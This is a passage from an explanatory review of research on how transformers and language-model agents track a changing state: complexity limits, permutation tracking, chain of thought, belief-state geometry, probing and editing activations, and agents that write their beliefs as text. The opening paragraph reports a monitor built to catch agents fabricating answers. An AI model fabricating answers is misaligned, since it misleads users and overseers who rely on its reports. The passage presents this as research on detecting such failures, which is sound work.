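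Kaynar and colleagues' results show that an extra check may or may not help. An early version of their monitor asked a model whether an answer was fabricated. Its 118 vetoes rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so a veto was little evidence that an answer was wrong. The later version used code to check the values and asked the model only whether the agent had answered a different question. Fabrication was 10.8% with this question added, compared with 13.4% for the code alone.

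A tool's category doesn't show whether its output can be trusted, either. A database query counts as an observer, but an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table will still get the revenue wrong.

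## How transformers compute a changing state

An agent that has read its tools' output correctly still has to work out the combined effect of its actions. This is easiest to study when the agent knows the initial state, which actions it took, and that each one had its usual effect. Its belief state then contains only one possible state, and progression (updating a description of the current state after each action) needs only the successor state axioms, not second-order logic.

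In implicit state tracking, a neural network receives an initial state and a list of known actions, and works out the current state without writing down the states in between. It does this within its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Progression applies the actions one at a time, but a network may compute the same final state in another way.

Some actions are much easier to track than others. Suppose an agent issues a long series of create, delete and list commands, and has permission to run them all. To tell whether the Archive folder exists, it only has to find the last command that created or deleted it. With Son and Baral's lock, the agent has to count the flips, because each one locks the lock if it is unlocked and unlocks it if it is locked. If the number of flips is even, the lock is in the same state as at the start.

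Suppose there are five files, and each command swaps the names of two of them. The last command that involved the name "budget" shows only which name that file had just before. The agent then has to find the previous command that involved that earlier name, and so on back to the start. Counting the swaps doesn't help, because their order matters. Mathematicians call a rearrangement of objects a permutation, so this task is known as composing permutations.

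### A fixed number of layers

Most language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token. It recomputes these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each token's list separately. The number of layers does not depend on the text's length. After the last layer, the model adds a new token to the text and starts again from the first layer.

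Because the number of layers is fixed, a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it outputs a token. The argument that this prevents it from composing permutations goes as follows:

1. A threshold gate adds up its inputs and outputs 1 if the total is high enough. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of such gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input.
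2. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that these circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that the numbers inside it have limited precision.
3. NC¹ is a class of problems that simple circuits can solve if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. David Barrington showed in 1986 that every problem in NC¹ reduces to composing permutations of five objects.
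4. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could compose such permutations at every length, TC⁰ would therefore contain all of NC¹.

Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NC¹, but this was still unproven in January, according to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026). A proof would have to show that some problem in NC¹ needs more than polynomially many threshold gates at any fixed depth. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) calls such lower bounds a central open problem.

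AI systems have since settled many old questions in complexity theory, but apparently not whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list from October, has 40 groups of results on theoretical computer science, and none includes an answer. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. TC⁰ and NC¹ are traditional classes, so the limit on transformers still depends on the assumption that they differ, though few complexity theorists expect that assumption to be false.

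The limit also rules out only a transformer that works at *every* length. A transformer can handle long sequences with few layers by combining actions in pairs. For example, four commands might act on three files, A, B and C: swap A and B, swap B and C, swap A and B, swap B and C.

| Commands combined | A now holds what was in | B now holds what was in | C now holds what was in |
|---|---|---|---|
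| First and second | B | C | A |
| Third and fourth | B | C | A |
| All four | C | A | B |

A network can compute the first two rows at the same time, then combine them to get the third. Each further round doubles the number of commands covered, so 100 commands take 7 rounds and a million take 20. This works because composing permutations is associative, which means the commands can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order.

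Each row describes what a sequence of commands does to *any* starting arrangement. Progression computes the state after the second command and uses it to compute the state after the third. The network in this example instead computes the combined effect of the third and fourth commands before it has computed the state they start from.

### What trained models learn

The existence of a solution doesn't show that training will find it, but researchers already had evidence that language models compute some kind of state. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, to recover facts about the situation a text described. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues recovered the positions of the pieces from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. When they altered the encoded board,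 the model's predicted moves changed to match. But these results didn't settle how a model computes the state. In 2024, another group argued that Othello-GPT relied on a large collection of heuristics.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, of either three or five objects, and trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to give the arrangement after each permutation. Most of the models were small, with Pythia-160M as the default. To study how the models tracked the arrangement, they compared them with four methods that a transformer might use.

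| Method | How it works | Sign of it in the layers | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one more action in each layer | The length of sequence solved grows by a fixed amount per layer | No |
| Parallel | Handles the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers | Sequences of every length are solved after the same few layers | No |
| Associative | Combines neighbouring stretches of actions | The length solved doubles with each layer | Yes |
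| Parity-associative | Computes parity first, then combines stretches | Parity is available early for every length, but the length solved still only doubles | Yes |

Parity is whether a permutation can be made with an even or an odd number of swaps. In the four-command example, the number is even, which leaves three of the six possible arrangements of three files. With five files, parity reduces 120 arrangements to 60. As with the lock, parity can be computed by counting, so a few layers are enough for a sequence of any length. The model still has to find the right arrangement among those that remain.

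No model used the sequential method for 100 actions, which is unsurprising because it would need about 100 layers. The absence of the parallel method is more informative, because with three objects the problem reduces to two kinds of counting, which a transformer could in principle do in a fixed number of layers. The models didn't learn to do this.

To identify the methods, Li and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to see where the arrangement and its parity first became available. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input. They changed the first action in a sequence so that the model gave a different answer. Then, one layer at a time, they restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence and measured how long this stretch had to be to bring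 back the original answer. The required length grew exponentially with layer depth, as expected if information about the first action moves twice as far along the sequence with each round.

In parity-associative models, restoring an intermediate stretch recovered part of the answer but left the parity wrong. These models also had attention heads (separate units within an attention step) in their early layers that picked out the odd permutations, which a model needs to count to compute parity. Li and colleagues found no such heads in the associative models. They caution that a real model may show all these signs and still use a more complicated method, so the evidence is more useful for ruling out methods than for confirming one.

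Both associative and parity-associative models were almost perfect up to about the length they were trained on, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. Parity-associative models kept getting the parity right for some distance after they started getting the arrangement wrong. Associative models generally handled longer sequences and also learned faster.

Which method a model learns depends partly on chance, and changing only the order of the training data can change it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative methods. Pythia models tended to learn the associative method if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative method if they hadn't. Model size made little difference.

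Adding an earlier stage of training could also determine which method a model learned. Models that first learned to predict parity then learned the parity-associative method, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. New models that first learned to predict the next item in artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative method. Training first on documents of random items had no effect.

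Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either method for situations described in ordinary language. An agent's record is easier to track in that most file commands don't rearrange anything and the agent can look up the last relevant one, but harder in that the record doesn't state every effect of every action. Actions in these experiments always succeed and have known effects, so the experiments don't test whether a model represents uncertainty about the state.

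### Writing out each step

A model avoids the limit on depth when it writes out its reasoning, a method called chain of thought. After each action it can write down the new state, which becomes input for the next pass through the layers, so each pass has to apply only one more action. A transformer can simulate any finite state automaton this way, using a number of written steps proportional to the length of the sequence. A finite state automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. The folder example is such an automaton, with four states and the agent's commands as inputs.

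Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether models learn to do this. Their three tasks each had 60 states and ranged from addition modulo 60 to composing even permutations of five objects, which is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Small transformers that wrote out every state learned all three, even for sequences with 100 times as many actions as the model had layers. Transformers that wrote no steps failed on long sequences, as did those that produced blank "pause" tokens before answering. This suggests that writing down the state matters more than having extra tokens to compute with.

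The models without written steps also failed on a task of intermediate difficulty that is in TC⁰, so the complexity classes don't fully predict what a model will learn.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the automaton inside a model that wrote out its steps. The permutation task has 3,600 combinations of a previous state and an action, and 60 of them lead to each new state. Activation patching showed that the MLPs in the last few layers mostly determined the new state. Many neurons in these MLPs were active mainly for combinations that lead to one particular state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a state in this way, 79.6% in the layer before, and 38.7% in the one before that. The sets of active neurons overlapped almost completely between inputs that led to the same state and hardly at all between inputs that led to different states.

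This is close to progression and shares its weakness that an error in the previous state carries over. When the researchers put false states into the written steps, the model ignored any that came before the latest one. But when the latest state was false, its accuracy on the next state fell to 1.7%. After training on examples with such errors, it gave the correct next state 89.6% of the time. Probes suggested that it was now retrieving the true previous state from its earlier activations.

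A state that an agent writes down becomes part of its record, so an incorrect one can mislead it as a false receipt can. If a model writes "the Archive folder now exists" after a command that failed, it may base its next step on that sentence. Encouragingly, Zhang and colleagues found that training can reduce this dependence, but their model could work out the true state from the list of actions, while an agent whose command failed silently has nothing in its record that reveals the true state.

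The automaton was also less general than a real one, which works on sequences of any length. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on sequences of up to 20 actions and tested it on longer ones. They compared it with an LSTM, an older kind of network that passes a state from each token to the next.

| Number of actions | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its steps | 99% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 52.7% | 24% | 8.8% | 0% |
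| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The transformer had learned the right rule for each step, but not how to apply it to sequences much longer than those it was trained on. It was a small model trained on one task, so the figures are weak evidence of where a large language model would begin to fail.

### Should the state be in the layers at all?

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that a transformer's layers are the wrong place to track a changing state. Within a forward pass, information never flows from a deep layer back to a shallow one. If the state after each action depends on the state before it, the transformer has to compute each new state in a deeper layer than the last, and it eventually runs out of layers.

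Even when a model has enough layers, its shallow layers can't use what a deep layer has worked out when they process later tokens. Mozer and colleagues give the example of Fred, who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash first took this to be a river bank and recommended footwear for fishing. When asked whether the bank was likely to have an ATM, it said yes. Research by Michael Lepori and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, suggests why. Its shallow layers represented "bank" as a mixture of both meanings, and only the deep layers settled on the river. Shallow layers would therefore process the ATM question without access to the right meaning.

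Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that transformers have ways around the first problem. The number of layers needed may grow only with the logarithm of the number of actions, as in the associative method. Models can also look back at the text instead of keeping a state, for example by finding the last create or delete command. And they can store parts of a state separately, such as the locations of two people, so that a change to one doesn't add to the depth needed for the other.

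These concessions considerably weaken the argument about running out of layers. That limit is unlikely to explain the loss of Gupta's files, for instance, because whether the folder existed depended on the outcome of a single command. The point about shallow layers is harder to answer, because even the associative method makes the state available only in deep layers. But the evidence that this does harm comes mostly from small or older models, and Mozer and colleagues note that newer ones make the mistake about the bank much less often.

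They accept that written reasoning solves the problem by returning the contents of deep layers to the first layer as text, but they call it a "cop out" for simple inferences. People don't have to keep reminding themselves how two characters in a novel are related. Writing everything down also takes time and uses up the limited amount of text that a model can process. A model also doesn't always use what it has written. When Gemini 3 Thinking was asked to think of a number between 1 and 100, its written reasoning gave 42 as the number, but it answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

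However, an agent's users can read written steps to see where the agent went wrong, which is much harder to do with activations.

Mozer and colleagues would prefer recurrent designs, in which a network passes its state along from one step to the next, as an LSTM does. They warn that many designs called recurrent don't help:

- A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token. This adds depth, but the state still moves into deeper layers with each action, so it only postpones the problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a looped transformer handled longer sequences than an ordinary one but eventually failed too.
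- State-space models such as Mamba pass information along within each layer. If the update is linear, as in the most popular versions, they can express no more than an ordinary transformer.
- DeltaNet also passes information along within a layer, but uses a different update rule. An extended version can track states that ordinary transformers can't.
- Other designs feed the output of deep layers back to shallow layers at the next token or block of tokens. These can in principle track a state indefinitely.

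The main obstacle is slow training. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which is a large part of why companies can train such big models. A network that needs the state at one token before it can start on the next must process the tokens in order. Mozer and colleagues suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence later, or passing the state along once per sentence instead of once per token. The extended DeltaNet can still process a training text in parallel. Mozer and colleagues report that combining a related design with ordinary transformer layers works better than either alone.

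## Do transformers represent what they do not know about the state?

Li and colleagues' permutation models always had enough information to work out the current arrangement. But an agent whose create command prints nothing can't tell whether the folder exists, so its belief state must include both possibilities. Researchers who say that a language model tracks the state of the world may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

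| Claim | Evidence needed | In the folder example |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the state | The probe predicts the state on new inputs, and does better than a probe of an untrained model or of the raw text | After a listing, a probe finds whether Archive exists |
| A probe can decode a distribution over states | The probe recovers the correct probabilities, including where these differ from the model's predictions of the next token | After a silent create command, a probe finds a probability of 0.95 |
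| The model uses the distribution | Editing it in the activations changes the output in the way the new belief implies | Lowering the probability makes the agent check before moving files |
| The distribution changes correctly | It matches a Bayes filter after each action and observation, whatever the history | After a listing without Archive, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.28 |

A model's activations can contain a belief that doesn't affect its output, and a model can use a belief that it updates badly.

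### Following every possibility

Tracking a belief state is harder than tracking a state because there are many more belief states. A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states. The four states in the folder example form 15 such sets, and an agent that tracks every possibility moves from one to another.

Automata theorists call this the subset construction. In 1959 Michael Rabin and Dana Scott used it to convert a machine that could be in any of several states into one that is always in a single state. Each state of the new machine is a set of states of the old one. The new machine is still a finite state automaton, so a transformer that writes out its steps could in principle simulate it. But if the old machine has n states, the new one may need up to 2ⁿ, and for some machines no smaller version exists.

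With ten fluents, an agent needs 10 bits to store which of the 1,024 states is the actual one, but up to 1,024 bits to store which of them are possible. If it also tracks how likely each state is, there are infinitely many possible beliefs over even two states. A network therefore can't have a separate group of neurons for every belief, as Zhang and colleagues' model roughly had for every state, and has to encode beliefs in activations that vary continuously.

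### Belief-state geometry

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for an encoding of uncertainty about the state. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Given a hidden Markov model's probabilities, a Bayes filter can compute the correct belief about its hidden state after any sequence of tokens.

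Their main example, a process called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Suppose it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.6, or either of the others with probability 0.2 each. The correct beliefs after a few tokens are:

| Tokens so far | State A | State B | State C |
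|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| A, B, B | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each row is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Plotting the points for all possible sequences produces a fractal, which the theory predicts before anyone trains a network.

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the last layer's 64 activations for each token. The predictions reproduced the fractal, even for the 80% of inputs they had left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't just an artifact of the regression.

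Mess3 can't show whether the network represents beliefs or only next-token predictions, because each can be worked out from the other. So Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). But no single layer contained the whole belief, so they had to combine the activations of all layers to find it.

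It makes sense to look for beliefs with a linear method because the probability of any future event is an average over the possible states, weighted by how likely each one is. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) proves this formula for a model of poker, where the hidden state includes the other players' cards. But a network doesn't have to store beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task without doing so.

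How the network computes these beliefs is a further puzzle, since a Bayes filter handles tokens one at a time and attention reads all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. They found that the computation has two parts:

1. Attention starts from the long-run average belief and adds a correction for each earlier token, as though that token were the only one. The corrections shrink with distance. With the probabilities above, each step back multiplies them by 0.55.
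2. The MLP adjusts the result, bringing it close to the correct belief.

Adding separate corrections isn't exact, because a token's effect should depend on what the observer already believed. After attention, the points therefore form a different fractal from the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues' formula predicted the shape of this different fractal well when tokens gave weak or moderate evidence about the state, and less well outside that range.

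The formula also predicted when a single attention head would fail. If the process moves to each of the other states with a probability above 1/3, the corrections should alternate between positive and negative, which one head can't produce because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head learned an incomplete version of the beliefs. Networks with two heads learned the predicted solution, with one head supplying the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

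These networks only predict, so their outputs don't affect the hidden state, and they update their beliefs by the same rule at every step. An agent needs a different rule for each command, since creating a folder and deleting one change its beliefs in opposite ways.

### Probes and interventions

A powerful enough probe can do the tracking itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a decoder that recovered the state of bAbI stories, in which people move from place to place, with 98.1% accuracy from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. But the decoder did just as well (98.5%) with only the input embeddings of the current sentence, which the model's layers had not yet processed. The decoder could combine the events itself, so its success was not evidence that the model had tracked the state.

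A linear regression on one token's activations can't follow a story in this way, but the model may not use the information the regression recovers. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), open-weight models often failed to apply new meanings defined in their prompts, even when their activations encoded those meanings.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a belief it represents by editing that belief in the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. Balcells, Lee and colleagues ran this test on six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study, so the language models had to learn the patterns from the prompt. Linear probes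 recovered the correct beliefs with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

The researchers then replaced the encoded beliefs at the last ten letters. The models' predictions shifted to what the new belief implied, and were often about as accurate for that belief as the unedited predictions had been for the original. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the models use something in the edited activations, but they may be using only the next-token probabilities, which are part of what a belief contains. When Balcells and colleagues edited beliefs while keeping these probabilities fixed, they could detect the change in later layers but couldn't establish whether it affected any later predictions.

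The models also didn't fully use the information they had. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five letters, although for most of the processes its activations contained enough information to do better.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied a setting closer to an agent's. They trained transformers to predict the behaviour of simulated agents, each responding to what another does. Probes recovered the correct belief about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When they replaced the belief about one agent, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one that is correct for the new belief.

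This study also suggests how a network can avoid the exponential growth in belief states. With five agents passing messages around a ring, a joint belief about all of them needs 59,048 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 40. The trained networks used about as many dimensions as the separate beliefs need.

Separate beliefs are enough only if the observer sees everything that passes between the agents. In another experiment, hiding one agent's output raised the number of dimensions needed for a correct belief from 8 to about 22, and the networks' representations grew too. In the folder example, a model that stored separate beliefs about permission and the folder would lose the connection between them after a silent create command, as would a table that marks each one as unknown. The transformer in this study also only observes the simulated agents, and its predictions don't affect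 what they do.

### Do different histories lead to the same state?

A model that tracks the state correctly should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two tests that need only the model's outputs. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the model can tell which continuations are possible in one state but not in another.

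Checking only whether a model's next move is legal is much too easy a test of state tracking. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move over 99% of the time without tracking the board. Similarly, we can't infer anything about an agent's beliefs from its ability to issue a move command.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with noise in the distances, or random walks. The scores run from 0 to 1.

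| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The models also performed poorly on detours. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with the legal turn that the model rated lowest, the model trained on shortest paths produced a valid route only 6% of the time. The model trained on random walks still produced a valid route 51% of the time with 75% of the turns replaced. Vafa and colleagues concluded that even this model was far from having recovered the street map.

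Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. In 200 tests, they edited the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. The model chose the correct turn from that intersection 93% of the time with the edit and never without it.

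They traced the model's errors to failures in tracking its position on the map. On long and unusual routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the encoding of another intersection can interfere with it. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on detours from 63% to 72%. An agent could similarly represent the effect of each command correctly and still be wrong about whether a folder exists.

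This defence applies only to the models trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 13% and 17% of intersections that accurately in the two models trained on shortest paths, so Vafa and colleagues' criticism seems right for those two.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests a model's assumptions by repeatedly fitting the model to small artificial datasets and checking whether what it learns respects the structure of the states. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the results suggest that models tend to group together states that have the same legal next moves. An agent at a command line might therefore confuse a disk that has a given folder with one that doesn't.

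The taxi's position is never uncertain, but Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles in which the state is a set of possibilities. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" rule out some of the six arrangements. This is a small example of the subset construction. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements left one arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often gave different answers about what could be said next when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 (110B). These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better, but the results show that solving the puzzle is poor evidence of tracking the possibilities along the way.

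### Tracking what characters believe

A model can also represent what someone else doesn't know. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) studies stories in which two characters, such as Bob and Carla, each fill a container with a drink. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob couldn't see Carla fill hers, the right answer about his belief of its contents is "unknown".

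They found that Llama-3-70B uses what they call lookbacks. As the model reads the story, it marks characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance, and it stores the marks for each matching set with the word for the drink. When the question arrives, it works in two steps:

1. It uses the marks of the character and container in the question to find the mark of the right drink, such as "second".
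2. It uses that mark to look back and retrieve the word.

To test this, the researchers copied activations from another story into the model as it was about to answer. The original answer was "coffee", the second drink in its story, and the answer in the other story was "tea", the first drink there. Copying activations from the last layers made the model answer "tea", but copying them from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. The activations in those layers must have contained the instruction to fetch the first drink, not the word "tea".

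When the story states that one character can see the other, the model uses a further lookback to retrieve what the other character did. Copying activations from a story with that statement into one without it changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

This is strong evidence that the model uses these representations, though Prakash and colleagues tested only stories it had answered correctly. It is weak evidence about the model's own uncertainty, because the story states what is in both containers. Unlike a Bayes filter, the model stores the parts of the belief and combines them only when it reads the question. A probe might therefore fail to find a belief that the model could work out if asked.

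### When the network acts

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions in environments they could only partly observe. During training, the networks' internal states came to contain more information about the correct beliefs, and networks with more of this information earned higher rewards. The networks kept less information about facts that didn't matter for choosing actions. These networks weren't transformers, and the results are correlations, so they don't show that the networks relied on the beliefs.

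*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., October 2026) examined a transformer, gpt-oss-20b, acting in a grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The paper analysed 3,194 such decisions.

They estimated the agent's beliefs with probes for its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They estimated its values from its choices, using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that looks for values under which the observed actions make sense. Let V(s, a) be the estimated value of the state that action a leads to from s, and let E be the average over the decoded belief. The expected regret of an action then splits into two parts:

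- R = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)], where the maximum is over all actions a′. This is the belief–action gap, the value lost by not choosing the best action given the belief.
- I = E[max V(s, a′)] − max E[V(s, a′)]. This is the value of perfect information, or how much the agent would gain by learning the actual state before choosing.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the folder Archive exists. Moving the files there is worth 10 if it does and −20 if it doesn't, and asking the user is worth 4 either way. Moving has an expected value of 7. If the agent could first learn whether the folder existed, it would move the files if it did and ask otherwise, for an expected value of 9.4. If the agent asks the user without checking, R is 7 − 4 = 3 and I is 9.4 − 7 = 2.4.

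Neither part measures whether the belief is true. An agent that is certain a folder exists when it doesn't, and moves its files there, has R = 0 and I = 0.

Okcu and colleagues compared the action that the model chose after reasoning with the one it chose when they made it answer immediately.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret (R + I) | 0.681 | 0.582 |
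| Belief–action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. On held-out states, the position probe was correct to within one cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. The model could see the whole grid, so the drop may only mean that the position had become harder to decode.

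The estimates are rough. On unseen states, the value model predicted only 29.2% of the agent's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with about 25% for guessing. Some of the fall in R may also come from the method, which fits the values to the agent's own actions separately before and after reasoning, so a better fit tends to make those actions look more consistent.

Other results don't depend on the value model. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and asked for its preferred action and for facts about the grid. The preferred action changed in 682 cases, but an answer about the grid switched between right and wrong in only 14 of them. In three cases, which Okcu and colleagues present only as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026)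 describes a similar mismatch and uses reinforcement learning to train agents to act on what they believe.

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's decisions. When they added a sentence to its reasoning saying that its second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given the action it originally took a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. Editing activations was far less reliable for this model. A probe could predict how decided the model was from its activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, but pushing those activations towards a particular action produced that action only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random edit. Replacing all the activations for those tokens with ones from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. They may have edited the wrong layers or directions, so the model may still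 use the information the probe detected.

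## Belief states written in text

Researchers need a probe to read a belief from a network's activations, and editing the belief there does not always change what the agent does. Text is easier to inspect and correct, so several recent designs have a language model write down what it believes after each step. Most of them also drop the record of past actions and results, which reduces the compute needed for long tasks. Dropping the record is safe only if the text keeps everything from it that still matters, as a correctly computed belief state would.

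### Acting on the belief alone

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, tested a simple version of this idea. Their agent repeats four steps:

1. **Write the belief.** The model reads the task instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the response to that action. It can reason first, and then it writes a new belief. The prompt tells it to include all important new information and nothing about future actions.
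2. **Act.** In a separate call, the model sees only the instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action.
3. **Observe.** The environment responds.
4. **Rewrite.** The model revises its belief in the light of this response. It can no longer see anything older than its last action, except what the belief contains.

Suppose the agent in the folder example issues the create command and gets an empty response. It might write "the Archive folder exists" or "I issued a create command but don't know whether it worked". If it writes the first, nothing in the next call shows that the folder's existence is a guess.

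Lidayan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on 40 tasks in each of five environments, including Wordle, Mastermind and a simulated customer-service desk. In many cases, the models succeeded less often with only their beliefs than with the full history. The largest drops were 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 58% for DeepSeek R1. But the models had less to read, because by step 20 the beliefs averaged 52% of the length of the history for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21% for DeepSeek V3 and 27% for DeepSeek R1. Gemini's beliefs were longer because it copied every answer word for word in two guessing games.

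The beliefs contained two main kinds of error. Sometimes a model drew the wrong conclusion from a new observation, for example by assuming that a secret code could not repeat a digit, and sometimes it recorded an earlier step incorrectly. Each mistake passed into all later beliefs until an observation contradicted it, and by then the model had often wasted too many turns to recover. Where the drop was large, models that wrote beliefs but also kept the history generally did better, which suggests that the harm comes from losing the history rather than from writing beliefs.

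Training closes much of the gap. Lidayan and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, and in some runs they added a reward for good beliefs. In one task, Combination Lock, the agent guesses a three-character code, and in another, ColBench, it questions a simulated user and then writes a Python function.

| Task | Full history | Belief only | Belief only, with rewarded beliefs |
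|---|---|---|---|
| Combination Lock, 7B model (wrong guesses) | 9.7 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| Combination Lock, 14B model (wrong guesses) | 8.3 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| ColBench, 7B model (tests passed) | 51.9% | 45.5% | 47.9% |

The 7B agents with rewarded beliefs needed about 60% less context than the full-history agents. On a third task, looking up the answers to 16 questions, a belief-only agent did about as well as a full-history agent while using a thirteenth of the memory.

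On ColBench, the extra reward is higher when the new belief makes the latest observation easier to predict. This encourages the model to record what it was told, whether or not it is true. After a false "success" message, the belief "the folder was created" would probably earn a good reward.

### Tracking progress

*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) replaces the free-form summary with a structured one. The summary consists of the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions the agent has tried in that stage, the actions now available, and any observations the model chose to save. In a single call, the model decides whether to save the last observation, names the current stage and picks an action.

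On eight environments from AgentGym, a benchmark for language model agents, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks. The best earlier model trained on the same collection of runs completed 65.4%. But PABU's training also replaced unhelpful actions in those runs with useful ones. Jiang and colleagues separated the two changes on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, using a small model:

| Actions in the training data | What the agent reads | Tasks completed |
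|---|---|---|
| All original actions | Full history | 48.5% |
| Only the useful ones | Full history | 80.5% |
| Unhelpful ones replaced | Full history | 84.5% |
| Unhelpful ones replaced | PABU's belief | 90.0% |

Better training data therefore accounts for 36 points of the improvement, and the belief state for 5.5. The belief state also halved the amount of text the model had to process.

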